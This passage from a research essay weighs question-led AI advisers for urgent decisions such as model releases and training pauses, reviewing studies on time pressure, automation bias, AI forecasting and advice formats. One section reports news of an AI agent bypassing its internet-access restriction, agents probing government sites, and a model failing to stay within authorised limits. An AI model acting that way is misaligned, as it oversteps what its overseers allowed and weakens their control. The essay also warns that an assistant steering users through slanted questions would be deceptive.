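Newer studies have extended this early result to harder tasks. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city councillors. In the scenario, a company that had contaminated the town's water offered to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining their decision.

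Participants could consult a GPT-4o chatbot during the first third of their time, during the last third, throughout, or not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements about which sources to trust, and lost points for mistakes.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
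| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

The best time to have the chatbot depended on how long people had. With 10 minutes, people who started with it wrote better essays than those who got it near the end. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, although the differences between individual groups could be due to chance. People who had the chatbot throughout the 30 minutes also remembered less than those who had no AI, and could summarise about two of the seven documents compared with three.

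When there was enough time, people who thought first and used the chatbot later also wrote less one-sided essays than those without AI, with about as many arguments. Some had argued only against the company's offer until the chatbot gave them reasons to accept it. A question-led assistant could do something similar by letting the head make her case and then asking about the side she left out.

This task is closer to a release decision than the alien puzzles, but the scores measure how well people argued, not whether they decided well. The chatbot also answered questions rather than asking them. The groups rated their own critical thinking almost the same, so a leader might not notice if an early AI answer had narrowed her thinking.

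Time pressure affects experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Half the images had a time limit. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases it led them to replace a correct judgement with a wrong one.

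The time limit did not make these reversals more common, but it made them worse. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier report of the same experiment, puts the average error in such cases at 19 percentage points without the limit and 28 with it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The laboratory head, however, may have long experience with launches but very little with incidents involving powerful AI.

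Researchers disagree about how general these effects are. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats the link between time pressure and reliance on tools as so well established that it uses time limits to check a new measure of reliance. Rosbach and colleagues call the evidence on AI and automation mixed. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for emergency clinicians, cites earlier work in which people with more time to decide were more likely to replace their first answer with the AI's. A leader in a hurry might therefore follow the AI's advice if she sees it before making up her mind, but ignore it if she sees it afterward.

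Slowing down does not guarantee more critical thinking. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people deliberated longer when the stakes were higher. They also followed wrong advice more often, though this was only a trend.

### Fast executives and fire commanders

Two older studies seem to give opposite advice about how to decide quickly. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) examined ten major decisions at eight microcomputer firms, mainly through interviews with their top managers. Four firms took between six weeks and four months to decide, and the other four took six to eighteen months.

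The fast firms used more information than the slow ones, but of a different kind. Their managers constantly followed current figures such as orders, cash and engineering progress, whereas one slow firm spent about six months forecasting technical trends. The fast firms also considered more alternatives, and did so at the same time. One firm that needed money negotiated with several possible partners while looking into bank loans, venture capital and a stock market listing. When its preferred partner withdrew, it quickly made a deal with another. A slow firm spent nine months on one product option and had no alternative ready when that option failed.

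Some questions might speed up a decision. Asking "What will you do if the new safeguards aren't ready?" might lead the head to prepare a limited release alongside the full one, so that she doesn't have to start again after a setback. The assistant should also have current test results and customer figures ready, because a good question is little help in an urgent decision if the answer takes a week to find.

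Chief executives of the fast firms also used an experienced colleague as a sounding board. A question-led assistant could do part of this job, but these advisers were often longtime colleagues the chief executive trusted, and they gave advice as well as listening.

Eisenhardt developed her conclusions from the same eight firms that illustrate them, so the study can't show that considering more alternatives made anyone faster. Better management might instead explain why some firms had better data, more options and quicker decisions. The fast firms performed better afterwards, but she calls this evidence tenuous because so much else affects performance. She also warns that an impulsive executive could decide quickly in a different way and make fatal mistakes.

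Fire commanders seemed to make most decisions without comparing options. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews about difficult incidents with 26 commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience. The paper identifies 156 points where a commander could have acted differently. Commanders compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of these points. At over 80%, they recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. They estimated that most of these decisions took less than a minute.

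In one incident, a commander sprayed water at what looked like the source of a house fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was unusually hot and quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered his crew out, and the floor collapsed within a minute. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but the researchers think he noticed that the fire didn't fit the usual pattern.

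If an assistant had asked him to list his alternatives, the delay could have killed people. A better question for an expert in a hurry might be, "Does anything here not fit?" It draws on what the expert already knows and needs only a short answer.

The study relied on commanders' memories of incidents, and some commanders had chosen theirs because they were unusual. The researchers often had to infer the options, and they did not judge whether the decisions were correct. The study therefore shows how experts remember deciding, but not that comparing options would have produced worse results.

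One of the fires burned for almost a week at an oil pumping station, and the local firefighters had never faced anything like it. They compared options, usually in groups, at 8 of its 22 decision points, versus 10 of 134 in the other incidents. An incident involving a new AI system may be more like this fire than an ordinary house fire, and the people in charge could mistake it for something familiar.

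The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because Eisenhardt's "fast" decisions took weeks or months, while most of the commanders' decisions took seconds. Comparing alternatives makes sense for a release planned for next month, but less so for an expert containing a familiar kind of incident. People in both studies also drew on earlier work, either following the firm's figures every week or fighting hundreds of fires.

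### When to stop asking

The release example provides a rule for balancing a question against the clock. The head should ask another question only if

expected improvement > cost of delay per hour × hours needed for the answer.

When she gave the safeguards a 95% chance of holding, a new round of attacks by testers was worth about 1.2. Suppose another question is worth the same and takes an hour to answer. If an hour's delay sets her back 0.5, asking leaves her 0.7 better off on average, but if it sets her back 2, she ends up 0.8 worse off on average, in which case she should decide now.

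If she can get the answer from a 20-minute phone call instead, the loss from the delay is only about 0.67 even at the higher rate, so the call is worth making.

Without valuing each question separately, she can also set an upper limit on how long to wait. No answer can be worth more than perfect information, which was worth 2.2 at p = 0.95 and 4.8 at p = 0.80. If she loses 2 for each hour of delay, no answer can be worth waiting more than 1.1 hours for at p = 0.95, or more than 2.4 hours at p = 0.80.

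The rule can make her stop too soon if she considers only one question at a time. One discouraging answer might lower her estimate from 0.95 to 0.90, which is still above the 0.88 she needs for a release. A second might lower it to 0.82 and change her decision. Asking both questions might therefore be worthwhile even if neither seems worth asking alone. An overconfident leader will also undervalue questions, as the earlier calculation showed.

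The harm from delay is also an estimate, and people can feel rushed even when waiting an hour would matter little. So the assistant could first ask, "What happens if you wait an hour?" For a release planned for next week, the answer may be "nothing". If an update goes out automatically at noon, waiting may do no harm until then but a great deal afterwards.

Sometimes the head can reduce the harm from waiting. Suppose an AI system is misbehaving during training and each hour of delay does 2 units of harm. If she can pause the training, and the pause does only 0.3 units of harm an hour, the question valued at 1.2 is again worth asking. She should pause first and then ask, unless the pause would itself do serious harm or be hard to reverse.

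### Decisions that take minutes, days or weeks

Some decisions leave little time for questions. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). People have to contain a live incident like this within minutes or hours, because the system could do more harm while they talk.

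By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a wider pause in training its most capable models. Leaders can often take days over such a decision once they have dealt with the immediate danger. However, OpenAI may not have taken the five days between these dates to decide, because the Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer instead (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026).

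On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved a public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. If a laboratory finds such a problem early enough, it has weeks to decide, which leaves time for more tests and several sessions of questions. But even the quickest strategic decisions in Eisenhardt's study took about six weeks.

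The public records found for these events don't show anyone using question-led AI, so the events illustrate only how much time such decisions might allow.

One emergency can also involve several of these deadlines. Decision-makers may have only minutes to decide whether to stop a training run, but they can usually wait to decide whether to restart it. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. A question such as "What result would make you confident?" would be a distraction during the first hour, but it is central to deciding whether to restart.

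### Ways to save time

Before a crisis, the assistant could ask the head what evidence would justify stopping a training run, who may stop it, and what would happen to customers if that person were wrong. Her answers could become a one-page plan, such as "If an agent reaches an outside system, stop the run, then call the security team." One of the fast firms in Eisenhardt's study planned for the worst outcome of each major decision, which an executive called "knowing your way out".

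The plan may not fit the real event, and it can go out of date as models and staff change. Someone who follows it rigidly might miss details that don't fit, like the heat and quiet in the burning house. The head also spends time on emergencies that may never happen. Still, planning ahead is the only one of these approaches that lets her think at length without delaying the response.

When a decision is urgent, the assistant should ask no more than two or three questions. For a decision about a pause, it might ask what happens if the head waits, whether she can undo the pause, and what would show that it was a mistake. A fixed limit keeps the delay short and predictable, which may make her more willing to use the assistant.

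But the most useful question may depend on the answers to earlier ones. In the first conversation about the release, the question about what the testers knew came third, so a limit of two would have excluded it. A one-sided choice of questions would also be harder to correct with so few. The assistant could treat the limit as a default and ask one more question if the answer could clearly change the decision and the delay would do little harm.

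When a decision is urgent, the assistant's answer should come first and the review afterwards. In an emergency, the assistant could recommend stopping the run, give its main reason, and question the head once the danger has passed. Results from Swaroop and colleagues and from Zhi and colleagues suggest that starting with the AI's answer can help when time is short.

The head would be more exposed to bad advice when she had least time to check it. A later review might not fully restore her independent thinking either. In the water contamination task, extra time helped people much less when they had started with the AI's answers. People who had the chatbot for only the first third of the session scored 3.80 with 10 minutes and 4.51 with 30, while those who had no AI scored 2.75 with 10 minutes and 5.76 with 30.

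She could reduce this risk by writing down her own choice in one sentence before she sees the recommendation. In the alien puzzles, people took 14 seconds longer when they answered first than when they saw the advice first, but they followed fewer bad recommendations.

The review can still change the outcome if the first action is reversible. If the head has paused a training run, she can question the recommendation that afternoon and restart the run the next day. If she has released a model that anyone can download, she can't recall the downloaded copies, though the review may help her make a better decision next time.

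## What is lost when an AI that knows more holds back its conclusion?

Suppose the assistant has read every log from a model's safety tests and concluded that the safeguards will probably fail. The laboratory head has read a two-page summary and believes they will hold. If the assistant only asks questions, she may release the model, because questions can't give her the facts she lacks and she may not work them out herself. The strongest objection to question-led assistance is that when an AI has better judgment than the person it is helping, withholding its conclusion makes that person's decisions worse.

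### How good AI judgement has become

Recent forecasting results strengthen the objection. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, the scores of several AI systems on a test of predictions about real events were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The Metaculus Cup avoids this problem because people and AI systems enter the same tournament. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth.

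AI has also done well at judging business projects. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), language models, 346 managers and three investors predicted which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, while fundraising was still under way. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, ordered 79% of project pairs correctly. The best investor managed 67%, and the managers' combined ranking managed 56%, which is close to guessing. Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's was less accurate than using Gemini's alone. With only 30 projects, though, the gap between Gemini and the best investor could be due to chance (p = .063).

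A release decision calls for harder predictions about what would happen if the head released the model and what would happen if she waited. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations with experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, says that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions like these when the institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts expected gradual improvement but thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on such questions. The post adds that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which is worrying for decisions about AI.

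A model that forecasts well may not give good strategic advice either. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested models on seven common business tensions. The models mostly favoured fashionable answers, such as long-term over short-term strategies, whatever the company's circumstances. If a verdict stays the same when the facts change, the head learns nothing from it about her own case. She could check for this by altering the test results in a copy of the briefing and asking again.

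### When following the AI beats answering its questions

In an invented example, the head makes the right decision 70% of the time alone and 78% of the time after good questions. If she always followed the AI's verdict, she would be right as often as the AI, so following it beats questioning only if the AI is right more than 78% of the time. With an assistant that asks questions but never gives its verdict, she would make seven fewer right decisions in every hundred than by following the verdict if the AI is right 85% of the time, and three more if it is right 75% of the time.

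That comparison leaves out decisions she makes without the assistant. Suppose practice with questions raises her accuracy on those from 70% to 74%, while following verdicts leaves it at 70%. If she makes one unaided decision for every assisted one, the AI now has to be right more than 82% of the time to come out ahead. In general, the threshold is

78 + (unaided decisions per assisted decision × percentage points gained on each).

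If she makes two unaided decisions for every assisted one, the threshold rises to 86%, and the 85% adviser falls below it. But nobody has measured this gain for strategic decisions, and the tutoring trials showed little transfer. If the gain is zero, or if she will always have the assistant with her, the threshold goes back to 78%.

She could also hear the verdict and overrule it when she thinks it is wrong. An adviser that is right 85% of the time gives 85 right verdicts for every 15 wrong ones, so on a choice between two options, overruling it raises her accuracy above the adviser's only if she is nearly six times as likely to overrule a wrong verdict as a right one. If she overrules 40% of the wrong verdicts and 5% of the right ones, her accuracy rises to about 87%. If she still overrules 40% of the wrong ones but 10% of the right ones, it falls to 82.5%.

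### A figure that nobody can measure

A head of strategy doesn't know whether her AI is right 85% or 75% of the time, because she never sees how the options she rejected would have turned out.

Even if she could tell which verdicts were right, she would need many decisions to measure the AI's accuracy. If the AI got 85% of n decisions right, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / n). It would take about 100 decisions to reduce that margin to seven percentage points, enough to separate 85% from 78%. A laboratory with four major releases a year would need 25 years, and it would have replaced the AI many times by then. The objection is right that holding back a better judgement does harm, but the head can't establish that the AI's judgement on releases is better.

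An AI adviser's errors may also repeat across every laboratory that uses it. Suppose five laboratories face the same kind of release decision. Their leaders could each decide for themselves after being asked good questions, in which case their errors are independent, or they could all follow the same AI's advice.

| | At least one laboratory wrong | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate leaders, each right 78% of the time | 71% | 0.05% |
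| One shared AI, right 85% of the time | 15% | 15% |

In this example, the shared AI is safer if a single bad release is enough to cause a disaster, but separate judgement is much safer if avoiding disaster depends on at least one laboratory noticing what the others missed. Real leaders read the same news and share many assumptions, so the chance that five separate leaders would all go wrong would be higher than 0.05%.

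Using AI from different companies might not restore much independence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models can agree simply because some questions are hard for all of them, so how excessive their agreement looks depends on the baseline. Spiro found no sign that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors, although the test was too weak to rule out a modest effect.

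A stricter measure, used in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), is whether two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. A laboratory could apply it to invented release cases with several wrong options before treating a second AI as a second opinion.

### Facts and verdicts

The objection combines two kinds of withholding. "The testers never saw how the safeguards worked" is a fact the head needs in order to reason well. "You should delay" is a verdict based on facts, predictions and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

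An assistant has little reason to withhold relevant facts from someone making a real decision. The self-explanation research doesn't support hiding them, because the students it studied had a correct text to work from. Supplying facts fully answers the first half of the objection, as long as the assistant doesn't pick only those that favour one side.

Giving an estimate is a middle option between giving only facts and giving a verdict. Under the payoffs used earlier, the head should release the model only if the safeguards have more than an 88% chance of holding. If the assistant tells her the chance is about 60%, it has almost told her to delay, but she can still ask what the estimate rests on and apply her own view of how bad a failure would be. Estimates also draw on an ability AI has demonstrated, since the forecasting tests score probabilities rather than decisions.

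### Four formats compared

An assistant can combine facts, questions and a verdict in different orders. The table compares four formats by what the leader could learn and which errors could remain. The entries are inferences because no trial has compared all four.

| Format | What the leader learns | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Where her own reasoning has gaps | Missing facts, and mistakes the AI noticed but didn't mention |
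| Facts plus questions | How the facts bear on her choice | Poor weighing of the facts, or a one-sided selection of them |
| Her written view, then questions, then the AI's verdict | Where she and the AI disagree, and why | She may cling to her first view or give it up too easily |
| The AI's verdict, then questions | Why the AI reached its view, if she examines it | She may demand too little evidence, or never form a view of her own |

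Asking only questions has the weakest support as a way to help a leader who lacks facts. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, the questions that helped people were about statements that contained all the information they needed. People often struggled to answer the question-only chatbot built by Park and colleagues.

**Facts plus questions** drew out the most reasons in Park's study. Benk and Miller's experiment offers some evidence about learning, although its tool supplied evidence without asking questions. Everyone got better with practice at telling real themes from false ones, and the group that explored evidence without a verdict improved most. People who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, came to demand less evidence as they went on, but the evidence-only group did not.

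**Writing down a view first** has support from an experiment with an investment task. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts and Zhang, 2025) compared an AI that made recommendations with one that built on the reasons a person had already written down. Building on people's reasons fitted better with their own thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but the recommendations offered more new insights and took less effort. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), a follow-up on the same experiment, reports that people seemed to feel more ownership of their decisions when the AI built on their reasons, and tended to blame the recommending AI when things went badly. It suggests offering support once someone has a rough idea but is still working out the pros and cons. The head could therefore write a few sentences before hearing from the AI, rather than a finished case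 that she would feel bound to defend.

Giving the verdict first may do less harm than the risk of anchoring suggests. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial in medical diagnosis, gave clinicians an AI's opinion either before or after they formed their own. Those who got it first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than clinicians who used conventional resources, and those who got it second scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. If the AI gives its verdict first, the laboratory could also require the head to write down a reason before she accepts it, a requirement that made the students studied by Tao and colleagues more selective.

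### Doctors who improved on weak advice

An AI can help by stating its conclusion, even if its conclusions are often wrong. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the treatment doctors had given. That advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in many parts of the body. So an adviser's average record can mislead a leader who wants help with her hardest decisions.

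The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians between four and six complex cases, with 14 to 16 possible treatments for each. A panel of five experts had rated every treatment in advance. The table shows how often physicians chose a treatment with the top rating.

| Help from the AI | Top-rated choices | If physicians had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
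| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did reliably better than those who saw options to avoid, but no format reliably beat having no help. The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% is striking. Physicians copied the recommended treatment more often than they would have chosen it unaided, and about as much when it was poor as when it was good. But when it was poor, many chose a neighbouring treatment, for example by accepting the suggested fluids and changing the drugs. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". These neighbouring choices were much more likely to be top-rated than choices further away. A few physicians said the AI had made them think harder, including one who felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

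This is evidence against the assumption that a verdict stops people from thinking. A single clear recommendation seems to have given the physicians something definite to improve on, although the researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect the physicians' reasoning. The laboratory head might likewise change a recommended two-month delay to an immediate release to a few trusted customers.

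However, critical care physicians regularly treat sepsis and know which changes to a plan are sensible, while few people have much experience releasing powerful AI models. The researchers measured decisions against expert opinion, not patients' survival, and none of their formats used questions.

### Silence now and advice later

Holding back a verdict may also change how people treat the next one. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 455 people who each made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They answered first, then saw the AI's response and could change their answer. For half of them, the AI displayed "No advice available." on two of the first six decisions. The rest always got advice. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and nobody learned whether they had been right.

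Among the 30% who rated their financial skills highest, people who had experienced the silences accepted 53.3% of the later advice, while those who had always received advice accepted 38.2%. Everyone else accepted 68.1% after silences and 73.4% without them, a drop that could be due to chance. The difference in the silences' effect between the two groups was statistically significant.

The silences seem to have kept the self-rated experts from accepting less advice over time, rather than making them keener on it. When their first answers were wrong, experts who always got advice accepted 56.7% of it early on and 41.4% later, while acceptance stayed roughly level among those whose AI was sometimes silent. The researchers suggest that judging one recommendation after another is tiring, and experts did report less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent. But the study estimates that this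 reduced effort accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point difference.

The groups also differed in a way that complicates the comparison. When the AI said nothing to one group, it suggested that the other switch to a particular good option, even if they had already chosen an equally good one. The experts may have grown tired of unnecessary suggestions, although the researchers found no sign that disagreement with the AI caused the decline.

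A leader who considers herself an expert may be more willing to listen to an assistant that gives its verdict only on a few important points, while a less confident leader may feel abandoned. The study can't show that holding back improves decisions overall, because the AI always had sound advice and withheld it at random. It also offered nothing in place of the advice, whereas a question would give the leader more work to do.

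### A laboratory head and a minister

The laboratory head reading safety test results has her own expertise and, for a planned release, enough time to write down her view before the assistant gives its own. She writes that she would release the model and puts the chance that the safeguards will hold at 95%. The assistant gives her two facts from the logs: the testers never saw the safeguards' design, and in 3 of 200 attacks the model gave part of a dangerous answer before stopping. It asks how each fact affects her estimate, and she lowers it to 90%. The assistant then says it would delay the release because it puts the chance at 70%.

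The assistant and the head still disagree, and they can tell from the difference what to examine. The assistant counted the three partial answers as failures, but the head knows that a second filter, which the testers had switched off, would have caught them. Each knew something the other didn't, so neither should simply defer. If the head had seen the assistant's verdict first, she might have accepted it without mentioning the filter. But if the logs had shown a complete breach, the assistant should have told her before asking anything.

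A minister drafting rules for AI developers, by contrast, may know a great deal about law and what parliament will accept but little about how developers build models. Suppose his draft requires safety tests for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The assistant should explain at once that a model below that limit can sometimes be just as dangerous. Then it can ask which harms he wants to prevent and what a developer would do to stay just below the limit. Withholding explanations to make him think would probably waste his time and, if he resembles the less confident users in the abstention experiment, might make him less receptive later.

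He should be more careful with the assistant's verdict on the law itself. How much risk the public should bear is a political judgement that he has to answer for. The assistant may also come from a company that the law would regulate, so he has reason to check the assistant's facts as well as its opinions. If ministers in several countries consult the same model, the same loophole could appear in all their laws. He could wait to ask for the AI's verdict until he has a draft and the reasons for it in writing, and give both to critics who have not seen the verdict.

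### The case for candour

An assistant that hides a firm view behind questions may mislead its user. Suppose it thinks the safeguards are almost certain to fail, but only asks the head in an even tone how confident she is in the testers. It has said nothing false, but she could reasonably conclude that it has no serious worry. If her own security chief had expected a breach and asked only gentle questions, she would feel deceived when it happened. Hiding its view also raises the risk that the assistant will steer her through its questions.

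Withholding a conclusion doesn't have to be deceptive. Students who use a Socratic tutor usually know that it has the answer. The head's assistant could tell her at the start that it will form a view and share it after she has written hers, or sooner if she asks. If it has no settled view, it should say so. The drawback of this openness is that she may try to guess the assistant's view from its questions, or think less hard because an answer is available on request.

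The assistant also has to make clear what its silence means. In the abstention experiment, the researchers told participants the AI would give advice when it judged its input beneficial, but had actually chosen its silences at random. A real product that did this would mislead people. If the head believes her assistant speaks up only about serious dangers, she may take its silence as approval, even on matters it never examined. The assistant could prevent this by listing what it has and hasn't checked.

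The assistant can be candid without giving its conclusion first. It can wait while the head writes a paragraph, if waiting does no harm, but it should give its view before she commits to a decision. Her colleagues can then examine its reasons and find mistakes in them, which they couldn't do if its view had only shaped the questions it asked.
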